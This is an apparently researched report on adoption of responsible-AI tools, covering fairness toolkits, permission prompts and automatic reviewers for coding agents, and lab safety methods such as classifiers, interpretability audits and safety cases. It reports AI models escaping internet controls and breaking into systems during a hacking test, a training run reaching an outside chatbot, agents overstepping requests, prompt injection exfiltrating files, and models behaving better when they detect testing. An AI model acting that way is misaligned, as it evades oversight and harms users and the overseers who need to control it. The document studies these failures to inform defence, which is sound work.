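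In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), 20 practitioners used toolkits to make decisions in a simulated scenario. Both this study and Lee and Singh's found that people who wanted to use the toolkits often didn't understand how the metrics differed. Disparate impact, for example, compares the share of each group that a lender approves, while equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. If 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would repay, a model that made no mistakes would satisfy equal opportunity, but its approval rate for group B would be only two thirds of its rate for group A. The software can't determine which comparison matters for the product, so a person has to decide.

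*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) draws on sessions in which 11 industry practitioners thought aloud while using the toolkits, and on a survey of 56 others. Some participants tried to make a model fair by deleting people's sex from the data. This rarely works, because a model can often infer sex from details such as occupation. It also prevents a toolkit from comparing the model's results for men and women. Participants also changed their problem to fit the toolkit, or copied its example code.

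Copying an example is riskier with a fairness toolkit than with a cryptographic library, because the example includes a choice of metric that may be wrong for the new product. Toolkit designers can't solve this problem with a safe default, as designers of security libraries can, because no fairness metric suits every product.

### Toolkits and checklists as box-ticking

In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) investigated whether toolkits make practitioners think about harm or just give them boxes to tick. Many of the practitioners they studied ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it was appropriate, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. With enough metrics to choose from, almost any model will do well on one of them. Balayn and colleagues were also concerned about harms that fairness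 metrics can't detect because they don't come from a model's predictions.

Most toolkits also offer little help with workplace politics. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) reviewed 27 AI ethics toolkits, a category that includes guides and other resources as well as software. It found that they present ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and give little guidance on, for example, what to do when a manager does not want to hear about a problem.

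In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with practitioners, seeking a form of help that would fit organisations better. The practitioners thought it could replace improvised efforts with a regular process and strengthen the position of colleagues who raised concerns. But they expected this to work only if the checklist fitted their team's existing work and the company's culture supported it. They also worried that teams would treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Few teams were using such checklists at the time.

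Four years later, Madaio and colleagues observed data scientists and product managers doing the follow-on work themselves, rewriting checklist items for their own products and building them into the tools they already used. This freedom to rewrite could also weaken a checklist, because it lets a team remove awkward questions.

### Regular use since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, interpretability, privacy, safety and related concerns.

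Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360. Many participants first heard of these toolkits from the researchers. Studies since 2023 describe practitioners using them in their daily work, often to audit AI products, and adapting them to their companies' systems. Practitioners have also begun customising SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight what matters to a particular audience.

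Practices around the tools also changed. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually began with a public scandal or one determined employee, and people found biases "by happenstance". More recent studies describe established testing procedures and teams that look for bias in the training data before building a model. According to the review, Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially when their employers helped them learn the toolkits.

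The best evidence of a change in attitudes comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners felt that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. A difference in recruitment can't explain this result because the participants were the same. However, the finding concerns awareness rather than the use of toolkits.

### Regulation, dedicated roles and other causes

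Deng and colleagues associate the change with several developments. Companies created jobs for responsible AI specialists, who had time for work that enthusiasts had previously done on their own initiative. Companies also adopted internal policies, including compulsory checklists, audits and oversight committees. Practitioners told researchers that the toolkits had also helped by saving them from having to program every test from scratch.

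Regulation gave advocates an argument that managers would listen to. Many studies report practitioners using privacy law or the coming EU AI Act to win support for their work, and companies began preparing for some rules before anyone enforced them. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. This fits the view that regulation directs attention, since privacy law was already in force, but practitioners may have other reasons to care about privacy. Some teams took explainability more seriously once customers asked for it.

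Regulation did not always produce good practice. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, found that organisations often required fairness testing without providing support or qualified staff, so the testing remained improvised. The review warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but do not change the product. Legal scholars had documented the same pattern in personnel departments' responses to anti-discrimination law.

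These causes are hard to separate. A new law can lead a company to hire a specialist, who then introduces a toolkit. The studies rarely follow a company through all these steps, so the review can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Remaining barriers

Practitioners still lack training. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that even the people responsible for this work often lack the necessary expertise. In 2025, interviewees still struggled to distinguish between fairness metrics, and several studies from 2023 to 2025 again found that people trusted explanations they had misinterpreted.

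More than 120 studies also report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development. Specialists have to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, so they often have time only for a superficial check. Start-ups have even fewer staff available for this work.

More than 100 studies describe tools or guidelines that are too general for the product they are applied to. For example, a lender must follow legal definitions of discrimination, while a hospital needs to know whether a model misjudges patients' clinical risk. Most fairness toolkits also examine a finished model's predictions and give little help with earlier decisions, such as how to collect or label the data.

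Generative AI has made the mismatch worse. The standard toolkits were built for models that sort people or things into categories, but a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers, and a team may not know which groups an unfair answer would affect. Most studies in the review cover older kinds of model, so their encouraging results may not apply to teams building products on large language models.

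Some researchers now design tools with their intended users. The review counts 19 studies with proposals for a particular use, industry or stage of development, many of them designed with practitioners. Wang and colleagues worked with ten AI practitioners to design one of these tools, Farsight. It helps people identify possible harms while they are still drafting a product based on a language model, when changes are easy to make.

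### Reported use and actual fairness

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Three used contextual inquiry, observing people at work as Kaur and colleagues did, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a data scientist abandons a tool, but they can't establish how many data scientists use it or whether their models became fairer.

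The participants may also have changed over time. Once companies had created responsible AI jobs, researchers could more easily recruit the people who held them, who are also the most likely to use a fairness toolkit. Some of the apparent growth in use could therefore reflect a change in who was interviewed. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which developed Fairlearn. All nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well but are partly assessing their own work.

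Public software records provide some independent evidence, which is less encouraging. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 such projects on GitHub and also found uneven maintenance. These findings are consistent with the interviews, because most users may rely on a few well-maintained toolkits, and public records don't include companies' private versions. Maintenance also reflects the activity of a toolkit's developers, which may differ from that of its users.

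Google and Facebook judged their code analysis tools by how often programmers acted on the warnings. An employer could measure adoption of fairness toolkits in a similar way, by recording how many product releases a team tested, how many gaps it found, and how many it fixed before release.

Finding out whether products became fairer would take an experiment. A company could add automatic fairness tests to the work of a random half of its product teams, and later have someone outside the teams measure every product's error rates. The tester should choose the metric in advance, so that nobody can pick a flattering one later, and should report each group's error rate as well as the gap. In the lending example, the team could close the gap by refusing 30 reliable borrowers in group A instead of 10, which would hurt 20 more people without helping anyone.

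Such a test needs far more data than the example contains. With 100 reliable borrowers in each group, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 11 points, so the lender could easily mistake a chance change in the gap for an improvement. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,300 reliable borrowers in each group.

Once the model is in use, the lender also stops learning whether the people it refuses would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of them and accept some losses. It would also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Researchers have proposed encrypting such details so that companies could use them only for audits, but Holstein and colleagues' interviewees expected that convincing the people concerned would be a large part of the difficulty.

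## Permission prompts for AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Data scientists have to choose to run a fairness toolkit, but people who use AI agents face safety checks many times a day without choosing to. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and a computer-using agent clicks and types in websites and apps. Before many of these actions, the agent shows a permission prompt and waits for the user to allow or refuse the action.

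### What agents ask their users to approve

At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can by default also edit files in a chosen folder and run commands that stay within it. It has to ask only when it needs to go further, for example to open a network connection, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order, according to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025).

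Permission prompts share the features that led people to dismiss certificate warnings. They appear often, nearly all of them concern harmless actions, and they hold up a task the user wants finished. They can also be harder to judge, because each may concern a different command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line.

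*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The paper gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky either situation is.

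### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are safe.

The ways people avoid prompts are more worrying. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One person's settings always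 allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read the plans. The rejection rate doesn't show that they would spot a harmful command, because they may reject a plan for being a poor solution rather than a dangerous one.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent can work without asking for permission. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even if the user isn't paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with free network access could send out private files, and one with free access to files could change the system and escape the sandbox.

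Anthropic says its sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The company went further with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it did not expect people without technical training to judge commands. Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

A sandbox stops only what its rules cover. Cowork's rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request came from.

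### Approval by a second model

Some actions have to leave the sandbox. In 2026 several companies began using a second model to decide on these. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, a proposed action goes through these steps:

1. The program allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. For anything else, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
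3. If the quick check flags the action, the second model reasons about it more carefully.
4. If the second model still objects, it blocks the action and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

The table shows the error rates that the two companies published.

| System | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
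|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 0.4% | 17% of real cases; 5.7% of invented data thefts |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | 0.9% | 9.7% of invented cases of overstepping; 0.7% of invented attacks through planted instructions |

The companies used different test cases, so the products can't be ranked by these rates. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

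Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a similar check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

These checks are becoming the default. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October announced the same for most of its other apps. Cursor has made its check the default for new users. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sends prompts to the user unless they choose automatic review.

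### Whether people read the prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

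About three quarters of people in the survey said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra powers, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator access. But these are self-reports, and the researchers recruited partly through professional contacts and online groups for developers. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

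Anthropic hired a research firm to run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

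The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In the 2007 bank experiment, people using their own accounts heeded the certificate warning about 1.7 times as often as people playing a role. If real stakes raised the catch rate by the same factor here, users would catch about 23% of dangerous commands, still far fewer than auto mode caught. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, but these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large difference.

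Supervising an agent can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants supervising an agent concentrated on the path it had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page, although in 14 of the 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages when supervising. A prompt to confirm an order doesn't help much if the user has overlooked an unwanted extra in the basket.

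### Prompts and attention in one working day

Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions a day and needs permission for half of them, and its user is willing to spend 25 minutes a day on prompts. The user can then spend an average of three seconds on each of the 500 prompts.

If a sandbox removes 84% of 500 permission prompts, 80 remain, and the user has about 19 seconds for each. Eighty is a plausible number for Codex too. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, 72 of every 1,000 actions had to leave the sandbox.

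The second model in the same snapshot approved 713 of those 720 actions. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it had to ask the user. At that rate, the user with 80 prompts a day would instead see about one every three days, and could spend 75 minutes on it without exceeding the original allowance.

The calculation shows only how much time is available, and people may not use it. It suggests that a sandbox alone may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50 prompts, and 80 prompts a day exceeds that. However, the testers' count was for a single session.

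### Making each prompt count or removing a check

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that constant prompts make people less safe by leading them to turn the protection off. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

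People who read every prompt may be worse off with automatic approval. In March Anthropic conceded that the change was "arguably a regression" for them, and in August it still advised people to review important changes to live systems themselves. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. In the experiment with testers, however, adding the human check to the automatic one would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

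A further objection is that users may not know which check they are getting. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 and tested five commercial agents. They found that the commercial products often made people choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither see nor control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created a draft email without asking, even though they had set it to "Needs approval". The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it.

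In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people judge more strictly when they see fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants. A third group first set rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

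| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on everything | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model filtered the prompts | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

People who saw fewer prompts were no stricter. Those whose prompts came through the model's filter spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but their prompts were also harder. The people who wrote rules set 114 of 140 to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Yan later added more people to this group without random assignment, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

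Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. Everyone in the rules group who was asked agreed to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The experiment also doesn't settle whether people would read a prompt that had become rare, because going from 18 prompts to ten is a much smaller change than going from 500 a day to one every three days.

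People who see few prompts have to catch mistakes in other ways. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if users notice something going wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' work ran tests and inspected the results, but never made the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they found them.

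Narrower permissions are a possible compromise. *Options, Not Clicks* presents a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated boundary, such as one folder. The study's 16 participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with the ordinary version. This would reduce later prompts without giving the agent unlimited use of a tool.

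## Whether AI safety methods need the same work before laboratories adopt them

Anyone who uses a coding agent sees permission prompts, but most AI safety methods have far fewer potential users. For example, a technique for finding hidden goals inside a model is useful mainly to people who can examine the model's internals. For the most capable models, those people usually work for the companies that trained them.

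Safety methods have two main groups of adopters. A few frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and employ experts who can rewrite any tool they dislike. A much larger group of downstream developers build products on models that others trained, and few of them specialise in safety.

### What downstream developers do about safety

Gao, Lin and colleagues interviewed 18 downstream developers and surveyed another 86 for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). They also classified 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. They used "safety" broadly, to include bias, privacy leaks and unreliable output.

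The developers knew about the risks. In the survey, 97% rated the content of the data they use to adapt a model as very or extremely important. But only three of the 18 interviewees described examining a dataset's content to understand its risks, and eight trusted their model suppliers to have followed good safety practice.

Fourteen of the interviewees tested their models for safety, with very different amounts of effort. One team picked questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another scored the outputs and had people review the low-scoring ones. One interviewee complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough."

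Survey respondents rated a shortage of staff and poor documentation highest among the obstacles. 85% agreed that they lacked suitable benchmarks and monitoring systems, and 64% saw a conflict between safety and performance as a problem. Data scientists had made similar complaints about fairness toolkits. Company rules did not always help. For example, one interviewee's company banned "untrusted" third-party libraries without defining the word, so the developers sometimes had to decide for themselves what it meant.

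Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and interviewed 13 of them, plus five people from their own professional network. People who neglect safety had little reason to reply, so the average developer may do less about safety than those interviewed. The study shows that downstream developers want better tools and clearer instructions, but it does not show that they would use them. It also did not cover the frontier laboratories.

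### Four explanations for slow adoption at laboratories

One explanation for why laboratories don't adopt a published safety method is that it isn't practical for them to use. It may work on a small open model but not on the systems a laboratory uses for training. It may also need too much computing power, raise too many false alarms or have nobody responsible for maintaining it. At Google and Facebook, programmers ignored useful warnings from code analysis until the companies put them into code review, which supports this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar view of its own evaluation software, writing that sharing it "lowers the barrier for others doing the same".

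Another explanation is that incidents, competition and laws decide what laboratories adopt. A test that delays a release costs the laboratory money, while much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people, and a better interface doesn't change that. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for "government interventions that shift incentives", and another OpenAI policy statement asks for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". OpenAI would benefit from rules that also bind its competitors, but that fits this explanation, because a laboratory has less reason to hold back if its rivals don't.

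Laboratories may also build the tools they need themselves, which would make outsiders' improvements matter little, but their own staff would still have to do the usability work. Their engineers know the training systems, see unreleased models and can ask the intended users what is wrong with a tool, while an outside researcher has to guess. Even so, a tool built inside the company can be just as awkward, as Google's separate list of code warnings was.

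The most basic objection is that many methods don't yet work well enough to be worth making easier to use. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) makes this objection to training models on human preferences and then red teaming them, or testing them with hostile prompts. It starts with ordinary software testing, where a program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible paths, so testers can try only a sample and must predict how the program will behave on the rest. A language model accepts a far greater variety of inputs, and attackers keep finding prompts that the testers missed. Further training on fewer than 100 examples can also undo a model's safety training.

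Spelda and Stritecky conclude that these methods are "good for product development" but can't support safety guarantees, and that companies use safety practices and announcements to cover the gap. If they are right, making such a test easier to run could mainly make people more confident in an unreliable result. A method can still be worth adopting without a guarantee, as browser warnings and two-step verification are, though neither stops every attack. The decision should depend on how much harm the method prevents for the money and effort it takes.

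### Inspect, a shared tool for testing models

Inspect is free software that AISI released in 2024 for testing language models. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a way to score the results. According to AISI's *Inspect*, it includes components for common jobs, such as letting the model use tools, holding a conversation over several turns, or having another model grade the answers. Other programmers can add components, and a viewer inside the code editor displays the results.

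J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, had already worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular programs for data analysis and publishing, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). So Inspect, unlike many research prototypes, was created by someone with experience making research software.

AISI reports that governments, companies and academics use Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, decided to replace its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect. This is evidence against the idea that organisations with the expertise to build their own tools have no use for outside work. But METR doesn't train frontier models, so its decision may not show what the laboratories that do would choose.

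Laboratories may have reasons other than ease of use to adopt Inspect. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. If an institute that tests a laboratory's models uses Inspect, the laboratory has a reason to use it too, because both can run the same test and compare results. A list of the kinds of organisation that use Inspect doesn't measure adoption. Measuring it would require laboratories to report what share of their safety tests run on Inspect and how often the results change a decision.

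### The cost of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Spelda and Stritecky are sceptical about safety guarantees, but accept that there is some evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder.

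*Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025, describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. In automated tests, an improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

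A year later, Anthropic reported a version that added about 1% to the computing needed and wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It uses less computing than the 2025 version because it checks exchanges in two stages. A very small classifier, called a probe, uses signals the main model has already computed and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a million ordinary requests, the 2025 version would cause about 3,800 extra refusals and the 2026 version about 500, though the comparison is approximate because Anthropic measured them on different traffic.

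This is the clearest case of follow-on work on an AI safety method. Engineers kept the classifier's purpose but reduced its cost and its false alarms until the company could run it all the time. False alarms in browsers matter because they teach users to click past warnings. Users can't click past the classifier, but customers may complain or leave if it blocks their legitimate work.

The timing depended on Anthropic's safety policy as well as on engineering. The policy required stronger protections once the company could no longer rule out that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and began using these classifiers. Their computing overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% only afterwards, so the higher overhead had not prevented adoption. The earlier improvements to the prototype were probably still necessary,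 since few customers would tolerate a product that often refuses harmless requests.

### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal signals to find out how it produces its answers. In September 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was the company's first system card to include interpretability tests, which examined whether the model might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found internal signals linked to recognising artificial situations, suppressed them and repeated some of the safety tests. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

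Ordinary testing could not easily have answered that question, so the method had a clear use despite being difficult. The people who could run it also worked for the company that had developed much of it. This supports the view that laboratories build what they need, but it offers little evidence about whether engineers without that background could use it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides the best evidence that some methods are not good enough yet. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for separating a model's internal signals into features people can understand, did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. The team made research on the technique a lower priority. These researchers had the expertise, the computing power and access to the models, so poor usability can't explain their decision. Anthropic's classifiers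 later used the simpler probes.

Outside interpretability researchers are now getting some access to laboratories. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company, would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Access matters for tools as well as for oversight, because outsiders can't adapt a method to systems they aren't allowed to use.

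### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explained how AI companies could use them too, though it called the methodology "still early-stage". A company could argue that a weak model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. For a more dangerous model, the company would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm.

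In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said this incident had highlighted the growing risks, as had early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

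On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them, so it had committed itself to a method it considered unfinished. For a model like Astra, it would also need the harder kind of argument, because it could hardly claim the model was too weak to be dangerous.

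OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's protections from training to public release. 日本時事新聞 covers them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release. Reviewers examine both the model and its safeguards.

The timing suggests that the July incident pushed OpenAI to act, but evidence about Astra emerged during the same weeks, so the effect of the incident alone is uncertain. Existing rules are a weaker explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match Californian and European requirements, but it mainly covers released models and includes unreleased ones only in some cases. The main model in the incident was an internal research model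 that OpenAI did not plan to release.

An incident can explain why a company acts without explaining which protections it chooses. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The human response was slower than the detection. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job was not stopped until 2.5 hours later.

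OpenAI now has a central system, called Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the shared system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs. Like WhatsApp's automatic encryption, it protects people who have done nothing to set it up. The 35 seconds don't include the time spent deciding to give the order, but OpenAI also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

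Each explanation accounts for a different part of this example. The incident and Astra's abilities gave OpenAI a reason to act, its own engineers did the work, and central control made the protection practical. The example is weakest as evidence about safety cases, because a company can require a safety case without letting it affect any decision. Better evidence would be the number of training runs or releases that OpenAI delayed or changed because a safety case was inadequate.

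### Where the comparison with usable security is weak

Browser makers could test a new warning on thousands of strangers, but only a handful of laboratories train frontier models, and the people who use a safety method at one of them may all know its inventor. They don't need a simple interface if they can ask a colleague or rewrite the code. Downstream developers are much more like the programmers and data scientists in earlier studies, so findings from usable security probably apply better to them.

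Laboratories also publish little about how their staff use safety tools. Researchers could measure HTTPS adoption by counting encrypted page loads in two browsers, but no similar public data show how often a laboratory runs an interpretability test or overrides a monitor.

AI safety methods also lack an agreed measure of success. If a monitor raises few alarms, the model may be safe, the monitor may be poor, or the model may have learned to avoid it. Counting completed safety cases would reward laboratories for paperwork, whether or not it made their models safer. Even a cancelled release is hard to interpret, because nobody learns whether the model would have caused harm.

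There appear to be no published user studies of laboratory engineers or safety researchers using their own safety tools at work. The closest is an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The experiment is useful evidence about access, but it involved only four teams and did not compare an awkward tool with a convenient one.

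### A study that could decide between the explanations

A laboratory could settle much of the disagreement with an experiment on its own teams. It would prepare two versions of a safety test. One would be the researchers' published code. The other would run automatically on the laboratory's systems, with a limit on false alarms and a named engineer responsible for it. The laboratory would randomly assign each team one version. Separately, it would pick half of the teams at random and require them to have a result from the test before their model could move to the next stage.

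The experimenters would also plant faults in some of the models, in a secure environment, without telling the teams which ones. Over the next six months, they would count how often each team ran the test, how many planted faults it found and how many it fixed. If they counted only how often teams ran the test, a compulsory but useless test would look like a success.

| Explanation | Expected result |
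|---|---|
| Practical obstacles prevent adoption | Teams with the automatic version find and fix more faults, even when the test is optional |
| Incentives and rules decide | Teams that need a result use the test, whichever version they have, and few others do |
| The method doesn't work well enough | Teams miss most planted faults with either version |

Testing whether outsiders' work on usability matters would also require comparing a laboratory's automatic version of a safety method with an automatic version built by outsiders who had the same access to the laboratory's systems. If teams used both equally, the advantage of in-house tools would come from access rather than from who wrote them.

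The main difficulty is finding enough teams. Suppose 20% of teams would use the published code regularly and 60% would use the automatic version. The laboratory would need about 23 teams with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% would use the published code, it would need about 97 teams with each. Few laboratories could spare that many, and teams in one company would probably share code and advice, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. Several laboratories could run the same experiment and let an outside assessor combine the results, so that none had to show its data to a competitor.
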